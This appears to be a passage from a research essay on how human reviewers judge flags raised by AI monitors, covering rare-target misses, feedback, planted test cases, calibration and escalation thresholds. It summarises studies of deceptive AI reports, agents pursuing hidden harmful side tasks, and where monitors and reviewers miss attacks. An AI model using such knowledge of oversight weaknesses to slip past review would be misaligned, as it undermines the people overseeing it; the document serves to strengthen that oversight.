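The first row of the table is best if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second if it is about four times as bad. Researchers therefore can't tell from miss rates alone whether a stricter criterion is a harmful bias. They have to compare it with the criterion justified by how bad each error is. In the reviewer's queue, harmless cases outnumber attacks by 12.5 to 1. If missing an attack is also 12.5 times as bad as investigating a harmless case, the reviewer should need no more evidence than if attacks and harmless cases were equally common and the two errors equally bad.

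People may not consider at all whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. In the second row, that means missing half of the attacks.

Some misses are harmful whatever the trade-offs. When nearly every answer is "no", people get used to giving it and may respond before they have finished looking. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people could often correct such mistakes when they had the chance. However, Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in harder searches, letting people correct their answer or asking them to confirm it doesn't solve the problem. An "Are you sure?" button would take a review team little effort to use, but it probably wouldn't help them catch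 a subtle attack.

### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, and also found it when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

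Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and others in which people widened the rare category when they received no feedback, but became stricter about it when they learned after each case whether they were right. A person who gets feedback keeps hearing that "no" was correct, while someone who has answered "no" for a long time without feedback may begin to doubt their idea of what the target looks like. Across the 29 publications, feedback after each case went with a larger shift towards caution. In searches for a definite target, though, withholding feedback has usually reduced or removed the extra caution without making people widen the category.

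Both effects could occur in AI monitoring. "Suspicious" is a matter of degree, so after a quiet month a reviewer might escalate minor rule-bending they would once have dismissed. But reviewers probably hear about their false alarms and almost never about their misses, because investigators report back on escalated cases, most of which turn out to be harmless, and nobody reopens dismissed ones. This probably makes reviewers more reluctant to escalate. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect and made them too ready to report cancer.

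### Told the prevalence, and still missing half

People who know that targets are rare can become too cautious about reporting them, even without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous cells, called "blasts", and other cells. The students practised with feedback but got none during the main task. Before each block of pictures, the researchers told them what share were blasts. In the experiment with the most extreme shares, which had 57 students, one group saw 12 blocks of 80 pictures with 10% blasts and missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts.

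This bears on whether to show reviewers the PPV of their queue. The students had the correct figure and, if anything, it may have made them too cautious. The 10% share of blasts is also close to the share of attacks in the queue (8 in 108), although recognising a cell is much simpler than judging a transcript.

A company might hope to fix this by having several people vote. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven randomly chosen students on each picture, and at 10% prevalence the vote missed more blasts than the average student did. If three reviewers each have a probability p of recognising an attack, and their mistakes are independent, a majority recognises it with probability:

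p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time. If p is 0.489, as it was for the average student, the majority is right 48% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that percentage. In the other experiment, where the lowest share of blasts was 25%, individuals did better and voting reduced their misses.

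A team could escalate a case on one vote out of three instead of requiring a majority. If each reviewer independently missed 51% of attacks, all three would miss only 13%. But if each reviewer also wrongly escalated 3% of harmless transcripts, the team would escalate about 9% of them. Reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, although a later study by Kunar and colleagues found that a second reader reduced misses.

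### Changing the feedback and asking for probabilities

For their second study, Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The task was again to find blasts. Two thirds of the images stood in for real unlabelled work. Participants got no feedback on these, and 20% were blasts in every condition. The other third were "gold standard" images with known answers. Participants got feedback on these, and their performance on them determined who won the prizes. The researchers set the share of blasts among the gold standard images to either 20% or 50%. They also had some people answer yes or no and others use a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

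When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When half were blasts, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. The unlabelled images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the feedback images.

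Epping and colleagues then combined the answers of nine people per image. These are the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts:

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | under 3% |
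| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average recalibrated | about 9% | about 3% |

Averaging nine people's unadjusted probabilities also missed far fewer blasts than counting nine yes/no votes. A yes/no vote leaves out how confident each person is. If four reviewers think an attack is 90% likely and five think it is 45% likely, they vote five to four that there is no attack, even though their average probability is 65%.

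The recalibration in the table corrects probabilities that are consistently too low or too high. It takes a stated probability p and replaces it with f(p), using this formula:

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Both sides are logarithms of odds. Adding β multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a positive β raises every estimate. An α above 1 pushes estimates away from 50%, and an α below 1 pulls them towards 50%. Epping and colleagues chose the α and β that made the answers to the feedback images fit the truth best, then applied the same formula to the unlabelled images.

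For example, about three quarters of the images that a group of nine rated at between 29% and 43% after individual recalibration were really blasts. With α = 1 and β = 1.67, the group correction multiplies the odds by 5.3, which would turn a rating of 36% into 75%. A rating of 5% would rise only to about 22%, which still counts as a "no". This is how the correction could remove most of the misses while adding few false alarms.

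Correcting each person's estimates separately made misses worse. Epping and colleagues think such corrections can be unstable when each person has seen few feedback images, and can overcorrect when targets are rare. Averaging the estimates probably contributes to misses too. Suppose nine people each notice a different sign of cancer and each sensibly estimates a 40% chance that it is present. Together those signs may be strong evidence, but the average is still 40%. Recalibrating the average can recover some of the evidence lost by averaging.

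Reviewers could give a probability for each transcript, and the company could fit the formula to cases whose answers it knows. If half of those cases were attacks, the formula would give probabilities suited to a queue that is half attacks, so the company would have to adjust them for its real queue. For example, a corrected estimate of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In a queue with 8 attacks per 100 harmless cases, the company would multiply those odds by 0.08, giving a probability of about 19%. It should also set the threshold for escalation according to how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm would each do, rather than setting it at 50%.

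Better labels also matter for the monitor. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the various sets of labels, and the models largely reproduced the errors in them. The yes/no labels missed 28% of blasts, and a model trained on them missed 24%. A monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts would probably learn to miss some of the attacks the reviewers had dismissed.

The study was limited to one simple task and two levels of feedback, and attacks are likely to be far rarer in most review queues than the study's 20%. The users had also chosen to take part and were competing for money.

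### Planting known cases

The field experiment supports a remedy that airports already use. Threat image projection puts a fictional gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners at once when they have spotted it. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily learn which settings work best.

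Few other remedies have worked in the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Detection rose only when they interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. In the baggage X-ray version, described by Chen and Howe, Wolfe and colleagues inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which had a target, among 1,000 images with a 2% target rate. People then missed targets no more often at 2% than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same.

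Becker and colleagues scattered the known cases through the work instead. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 known targets to 250 real trials increased detection about as much as a block of 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, adding known targets raised detection of real targets from about 69% to 74%.

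The gain depended heavily on which targets the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding the other target, an O. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the target they had seen planted most often, which may explain this. If a company planted only transcripts in which agents steal passwords, its reviewers might get better at noticing stolen passwords but no better at noticing a sabotaged experiment. It should plant many kinds of attack, including kinds it has never seen in real traffic.

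Feedback helped but wasn't essential. Even without it, planted cases raised detection of the target that Becker and colleagues planted most often. They still recommend feedback, partly because people missed about 30% of the planted targets without it, and a missed target can't change how common targets seem.

Planting targets is less attractive when harmless cases look much like real ones. Chen and Howe compared it with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Under planting, one person read each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with fuzzy discs that imitated tumours, people probably found more targets with planting, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Only 14 people were first readers, so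 the estimates are rough, but Chen and Howe still advised against a clinical trial.

A company can estimate whether planting cases is worthwhile. Suppose it raised the detection of attacks by 8 percentage points and raised false alarms from 7% to 20%. In a queue of 8 attacks and 100 harmless transcripts, reviewers would catch about 0.6 more attacks and wrongly escalate 13 more harmless transcripts. If each investigation takes a day, planting cases is worthwhile when missing an attack is worse than losing about 20 working days. Reviewers also need time to read the planted cases. Making attacks half of that queue would require 92 planted cases, which nearly doubles the reading, while making them 20% would require 17.

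Planted cases could also test whether the monitor's highlighting causes reviewers to miss attacks. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that computer prompts on simulated mammograms reduced misses when they marked the right place, but increased misses when the prompts were wrong. So some planted transcripts should contain an attack somewhere other than in the command the monitor highlights.

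Researchers have also raised detection by falsely telling people that they missed more targets than they did. A company that did this to its reviewers would risk their trust in all its feedback. It could instead tell them promptly about the planted attacks they really missed.

The greatest practical risk is that reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases. A transcript written for a test might mention an engineer nobody has heard of, or be written in the same style as the last ten tests. Reviewers would then score well on planted attacks by noticing these clues instead of the attack itself, and the company would conclude that they were good at finding real ones. Reviewers can know that some cases are planted, as long as they can't tell which. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and why they were there, and people still became more willing to report a target.

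Evans and colleagues disguised the cases they planted among the radiologists' real ones. They invented names and identification numbers, matched them with suitable records, and revealed that a case was planted only if someone tried to file an abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case, but each saw only about eight in nine months, far too few to make cancer seem common. Half the planted cases were healthy, so recognising one would not have revealed whether it showed cancer. A company could do the same by editing real harmless transcripts, adding an attack to some and only innocent changes to others. It could then occasionally ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, their scores on planted attacks are a poor guide to how many real ones they would catch.

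## How well people judge AI transcripts

A display can show a reviewer that about 7.5% of the queue are attacks, but the reviewer has to read the transcripts to find out which ones. How well reviewers read them matters more than any display, because accurate reading can overcome a bad initial estimate, and poor reading leads to mistakes even when the estimate is correct. In the few studies that tested people on records of AI behaviour, their accuracy ranged from good to worse than guessing, and they were often confident when they were wrong.

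### How much a reading can change the odds

Suppose a reviewer reads all 108 transcripts in the running example's queue, 8 of which contain attacks, and judges each one suspicious or harmless. The table assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on attacks and harmless transcripts.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Attacks judged suspicious, of 8 | Harmless transcripts judged suspicious, of 100 | Chance of an attack after "suspicious" | Chance of an attack after "harmless" |
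|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 40 | 11% | 5% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 20 | 24% | 2% |
| 95% | 7.6 | 5 | 60% | 0.4% |

If the reviewer is 60% accurate, their verdict is weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so a verdict of "attack" raises the chance of an attack from 7.5% to only 11%, and a verdict of "no attack" lowers it to only 5%. With 95% accuracy, the ratio is 19, and the same verdicts raise the chance to 60% or lower it to 0.4%.

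How much a wrong starting figure matters also depends on how accurately the reviewer reads the transcripts. The reviewer who confuses sensitivity with PPV starts out thinking that 81% of the queue are attacks. With 95% accuracy, they will put the chance of an attack at 99% for the transcripts they find suspicious and 18% for the rest. If they escalate whatever seems more likely than not to be an attack, they will still escalate mostly the right ones. With 60% accuracy, their estimates will be 86% and 74%, so they will escalate everything. If the display corrected their starting figure, those estimates would fall to 11% and 5%, and they would escalate nothing, so the display would not help them find any attacks.

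### Accuracy on unsafe and deceptive behaviour

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human judgements on questions like these, with 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question alone, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. Shi and colleagues then took the most common answer from each group of three. Many of the questions covered facts, culture, reasoning or people's preferences between chatbot replies, and had nothing to do with agents.

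Across all questions, people without help were right 62.5% of the time, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%. They made partly different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

Three of the eight datasets concern how an AI system behaves. These are the results on the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing:

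| Dataset | What people judged | Three people, no help | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | 85% | 78% | 84% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent's transcript was suspicious | 61% | 69% | 72% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive | 47% | 47% | 43% |

SHADE-Arena is the closest to a reviewer's work. Its transcripts show agents doing jobs such as answering emails or processing invoices, sometimes with a harmful side task. Groups of three people judged 61% of the transcripts correctly, while individuals averaged 56%. If the groups were equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless transcripts, their judgment that a transcript was harmful would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. That would raise the probability that a queued transcript is harmful from 7.5%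 to about 11%.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found even lower accuracy on the same benchmark. Groups of people got 42% of 64 SHADE-Arena items right, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini. The groups did much better on two other sets of deception questions, scoring 83% and 73%. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were so few items and the participants differed, but neither study suggests that ordinary people can reliably tell when an agent's transcript is suspicious.

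These results may not carry over to a company's reviewers, for three reasons. The participants were online workers, while reviewers at an AI company know how agents work and may be able to ask the engineer who set the task. The questions were also unusually hard. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, and dropped one about hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 96%. Finally, the mix of questions didn't match a realistic queue, where only a small share of flags are attacks, so the overall accuracy can't show how many attacks reviewers would miss or how many harmless cases they would escalate.

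The answer key may also be wrong in places. Shi and colleagues examined one SHADE-Arena item on which people seemed to have trusted a model's "suspicious" verdict too much, and found that the agent had in fact sent data where it shouldn't have. The key appears to record whether the harmful side task succeeded, not whether the agent behaved suspiciously. Reviewers should escalate even failed attacks, so some of the 39% of answers counted as errors may have been good judgements.

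People can also apply a different standard from the one in their instructions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked AI judges' verdicts on 30 records of agents' behaviour and disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had edited a file when it should only have answered a question. The person let this pass because the edits changed only comments or documents, but the written rule covered any edit. In two other cases, the person could not tell from the transcript what had happened. A review team would need a third option for such cases, because a choice between dismissing and escalating doesn't record that the transcript was inconclusive.

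People and models differed in useful ways on some Liar's Bench questions, which show an AI trading agent's report to its manager after the agent received insider tips. Among the honest reports, people correctly judged 31 that Sonnet called deceptive, and Sonnet correctly judged 2 that people called deceptive. Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive reports that people missed, while people caught none that Sonnet missed. A company that puts human reviewers after a monitor hopes for this pattern, in which the monitor catches the bad cases and people remove the false alarms.

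The robot tasks showed the opposite pattern. When objects and actions were clearly specified, people correctly refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. If Sonnet had been the monitor, those 48 would never have reached a reviewer. Companies probably monitor with stronger models, which should miss fewer.

### Counting the monitor's evidence twice

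A monitor built on a language model can explain in words why it flagged a transcript. This saves the reviewer time, but it also makes the reviewer's verdict less independent. Suppose a reviewer who would be 95% accurate alone first reads a plausible account of why each agent's behaviour looks suspicious. Suppose also that the account changes their mind in 40% of the cases they would otherwise have dismissed. They now judge 97% of attacks suspicious, but also 43% of harmless transcripts:

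0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.43

The monitor's influence lowers the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's verdict from 19 to about 2.3. When the reviewer finds a transcript suspicious, the chance of an attack is about 15%, not 60%. A reviewer who doesn't notice the influence will still say 60%, double-counting some of the evidence already included in the 7.5%. If the reviewer always accepted the monitor's account, their agreement would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 7.5%.

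Shi and colleagues' data on assisted answers suggest that an AI model's reasons can have this effect. In one kind of help, Sonnet listed up to three likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but without its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall figures moved little because people gained 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's on the questions that each model got right.

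The losses would matter more in a review queue, where 100 of 108 flagged transcripts are harmless. If people corrected the monitor as often as they corrected Sonnet, they would dismiss about 37 of the 100 harmless transcripts without help and about 21 with help. Real false alarms are probably easier to recognise than the hard questions in the study, so these numbers only illustrate why it matters whether help makes people correct the monitor more or less often.

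These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned. On the robot tasks, only 11 people worked without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. Some of the drop could therefore come from differences between the people in each condition. But the drop appeared with both kinds of help, and individual cases show how it could happen.

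In one of these, the trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips. In its report to the manager, it mentioned the tips but said it had not acted on them directly. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three people without help agreed. Sonnet's list included the answer that it was deceptive because the agent tried to hide the true basis for the trade. All three people who saw the list chose that answer, although they were less confident on average than the people without help. The answer key is arguable here, but the example still shows a stated reason changing how people read the same report.

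Earlier fact-checking experiments help separate the effect of showing people evidence from the effect of showing them a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) divided online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. Everyone judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

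When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected scored 79%, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help, scoring 64% compared with 61.5%. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing them its confidence score as well did not prevent this.

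When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers later, people had improved with practice and the selected evidence no longer helped them. The full version, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. A display that helps new reviewers could therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so a company would need to retest its displays as its team improves.

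AI help doesn't always make people less accurate when it is wrong. When Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers with explanations, accuracy rose by 17 points where the suggestions were right and did not clearly change where they were wrong. Breaking questions into parts helped with reading and factual questions but not with judging deception. The parts were probably about the subject of the conversation rather than whether the AI was acting deceptively. A monitor that summarises each step an agent took could fail in the same way, by describing the steps accurately but leaving out why they are suspicious together.

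The safest design on this evidence is to point reviewers to the relevant commands and instructions but hide the monitor's argument until they have recorded a verdict. This also gives reviewers information they can use to check the flag, which helped people in the alarm experiments. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a human judgement before showing advice, but they did not test this.

### Confident and wrong

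In two 2026 studies, people checked an agent's work, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The agent's standard interface lists every step with screenshots and summaries. They built a new one that also listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, each with a link to the relevant place in the record. Twelve employees of a technology company judged four answers with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

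| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the new one led to two more correct judgements because people rejected fewer right answers. The study had twelve participants, too few to detect a modest improvement, and the rise in confidence is also uncertain. But an interface that leaves the same number of errors undetected and makes people more confident in them would be a bad choice for a review team, even if it saved 40 seconds a case.

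Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In an earlier experiment in the same project, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. People found 39% of errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. A reviewer who checks only whether each step makes sense could make the same mistake, since every step of an attack can look like ordinary work.

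*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they had rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

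Most of them had not simply skipped the checking. The table follows the 71 cases through the stages that usually led to a fix:

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the task required | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two less directly. The most common reason people missed defects was that their checks were too general. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work would probably not have exposed the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

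A reviewer can make both mistakes with a transcript. Scrolling through two hours of commands is a general check, while asking whether the engineer authorised a particular command is a specific one. A short list of questions for each kind of flag might help reviewers make specific checks, though Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such a list.

Other measures were more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fixing. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their own thoroughness about 0.9 points higher, on average, for the one they caught. These ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. A company could ask reviewers how thoroughly they checked each case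 and recheck any where a reviewer reports less care than usual.

Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent ones. These results suggest that reviewers should understand the work the agent was doing, and that experts would do better than the online workers did on SHADE-Arena. However, there were only seven advanced programmers, and even they failed to fix 43% of the defects.

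A visible failure seemed to make people more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, a reviewer who has just caught an attack may be alert for the next transcript or two and then become less careful, which would add to the misses caused by attacks being rare.

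Neither study closely resembles flag review. The participants were checking for honest mistakes in work they had asked for, or imagined asking for, and no monitor had warned them of a possible problem. A flag might make people more suspicious and so more likely to find a problem. But most flags are false, and a reviewer who has learned this could approach a flagged transcript much as these programmers approached code that had passed its checks.

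### Displays for AI flags remain untested

No published trial appears to have compared counts, icon arrays or displayed predictive values among people reviewing flags from AI monitors, although a limited search could have missed one. The evidence for using these displays with AI flags therefore comes from experiments with medical tests, alarms and other tasks.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), the most closely related experiment, asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI system's advice. One version of the system was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A monitor that flags far too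 much might similarly make reviewers think attacks are common, but the experiment didn't test any way of presenting the base rate to correct this.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that the conditions for effective human oversight are not yet understood. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the human judgements behind AI training and oversight are "strikingly under-examined". They list biased judgement and limited attention among the main obstacles.

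The time required may be one reason nobody has run the trial. Researchers would need about 80 judgements of attacks for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of attacks that reviewers catch. With 8 attacks in every 108 transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 1,100 transcripts per display, which would take 1,100 hours at an hour each. Researchers would need still more judgements if each reviewer read many transcripts, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. Making attacks more common would save time, but people find more targets when targets are common, so the result might not hold for a real queue. A company that already plants attacks among its reviewers' cases could collect most of the data during ordinary work by randomly assigning reviewers to different displays.

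## When to escalate if the base rate is unknown

A reviewer who is 80% accurate and finds a queued transcript harmless should still think there is about a 2% chance that it contains an attack. Whether that is low enough to dismiss the case depends on how bad it would be to dismiss a real attack compared with escalating a harmless transcript. If a company can roughly estimate this, it can work out how likely an attack must be to justify escalating. But it may not know the base rate well enough to tell whether the chance of an attack in its flagged transcripts is above or below that threshold.

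### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a case is real. Escalating a harmless case costs C, which covers the investigators' time and any good work they undo by mistake. Dismissing a real case costs L, which is the harm that escalating would have prevented, minus the cost of the investigation. On average, dismissing a case costs p × L and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C. Escalating is the cheaper choice when:

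p > C / (C + L)

If C is one working day and L is 99, the break-even probability is 1 / 100, or 1%. (The earlier rule for reading transcripts, c / L, is the same rule, but its L is the whole loss instead of the net loss.) The queue in the running example has a PPV of 7.5%, well above 1%. Escalating all 108 cases would waste 100 days on harmless transcripts, while dismissing them all would lose 8 × 99 = 792 days. Escalating everything is therefore much better, even though more than nine in ten escalations would be false alarms.

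Careful reading can do better than either, but only if reviewers are accurate enough. A reviewer has to be right about 89% of the time for a verdict of "harmless" to bring a 7.5% chance below 1%. Groups of online workers judged about 61% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts correctly. If a company's own reviewers did no better, one reviewer's opinion would not be enough to close a case at these costs.

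The break-even point also depends on how good the investigations are. If investigators recognise only half of the real attacks they receive, escalating prevents half of the harm, and the break-even probability in this example doubles to 2%.

### When reviewers' hours are fixed

The formula treats each case separately, as if the company could always find someone to investigate one more. In practice, the number of investigators is fixed, at least for the next few weeks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compares the about 50 transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read each week with the roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. Even if only 1% of those flags deserved escalation, that would be 1,000 cases a week.

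When a team's hours are fixed, investigating one case delays another, so the team should start with the cases where it can prevent the most harm per hour of work. Suppose one case has a 10% chance of being an attack and would take five days to investigate, while another has a 4% chance and would take one day. If either attack would do 100 days' worth of damage, the longer investigation prevents an average of 2 days of damage per day of work and the shorter one prevents 4, so the team should start with the 4% case.

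The effective threshold therefore depends on the team's workload. It may be far above 1% in a busy week, when the team doesn't have time to investigate every case worth escalating. When investigators would otherwise have little to do, another investigation takes little time away from other work, so they can reasonably go below 1%.

A sudden surge of flags is the hardest case. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, clearing the backlog could take years (100 weeks). They accept that a company could review faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough. Meanwhile, an agent may still be running, so the longer a flag waits, the less harm an investigation can prevent. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing three minutes later, but it took another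 2.5 hours to stop the run.

When a team has fixed hours for investigation, not knowing the base rate is less of a problem for choosing cases. If attacks are ten times rarer than the company thought, the odds of an attack fall tenfold for every case, but the ranking stays the same, so the team would investigate much the same cases in the same order. The base rate matters more for deciding how many investigators to employ.

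### A test of the break-even rule on an AI reviewer

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested whether an AI reviewer follows a rule of this kind. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was asked to check one-page briefs written by another AI model. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of briefs had an error.

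When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it followed the rule quite closely, which is much better than probability matching. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing were almost equally good, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked everything.

In 96% of reviews, the model used either no lookups or all nine. A single lookup caught about a third of the errors. Lijo estimated that one lookup would have been the best choice at both 2% and 5%, but would have saved at most a few minutes per brief.

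The model did badly when the stated rate was wrong. Lijo gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% and told it the rate was 3%, just under the break-even point. It made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate for the same briefs, none went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% rate unverified but checked nothing.

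The experiment used one model, which had the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave. It is more relevant to the automated stages of a monitoring system. If engineers tell an AI filter that attacks occur in 1 in 100,000 transcripts, and the filter can choose how closely to read them, it may reasonably choose not to read them. If the figure is wrong, a caveat beside it may not be enough to make the filter read them.

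Lijo also compares the cost of guessing too low with that of guessing too high. In his mathematical model, a person who checks for V minutes finds an error that is there with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Someone who thinks errors are m times rarer than they are loses, on average:

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Guessing a base rate ten times too low leads to a loss of 6.7κ, compared with 1.4κ for a guess ten times too high (m = 0.1). These figures apply when errors are common enough that the person would do some checking with either guess. The difference suggests that a company unsure of its base rate should lean towards higher estimates.

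### No events in 30 million sessions

A company that has never confirmed a serious attack can't calculate a base rate by dividing attacks by transcripts, because the answer would be zero. OpenAI was in this position in March 2026, with no top-severity alerts on real conversations in tens of millions of sessions, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

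The 3/n limit used earlier for a benchmark's false positives, known as the rule of three, applies to this record too. If the true rate is b, the chance of seeing no events in n sessions is (1 − b)^n, which is approximately e^(−bn) when b is small. That chance falls to 5% when bn is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95%. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the upper limit on the rate is 1 in 10 million.

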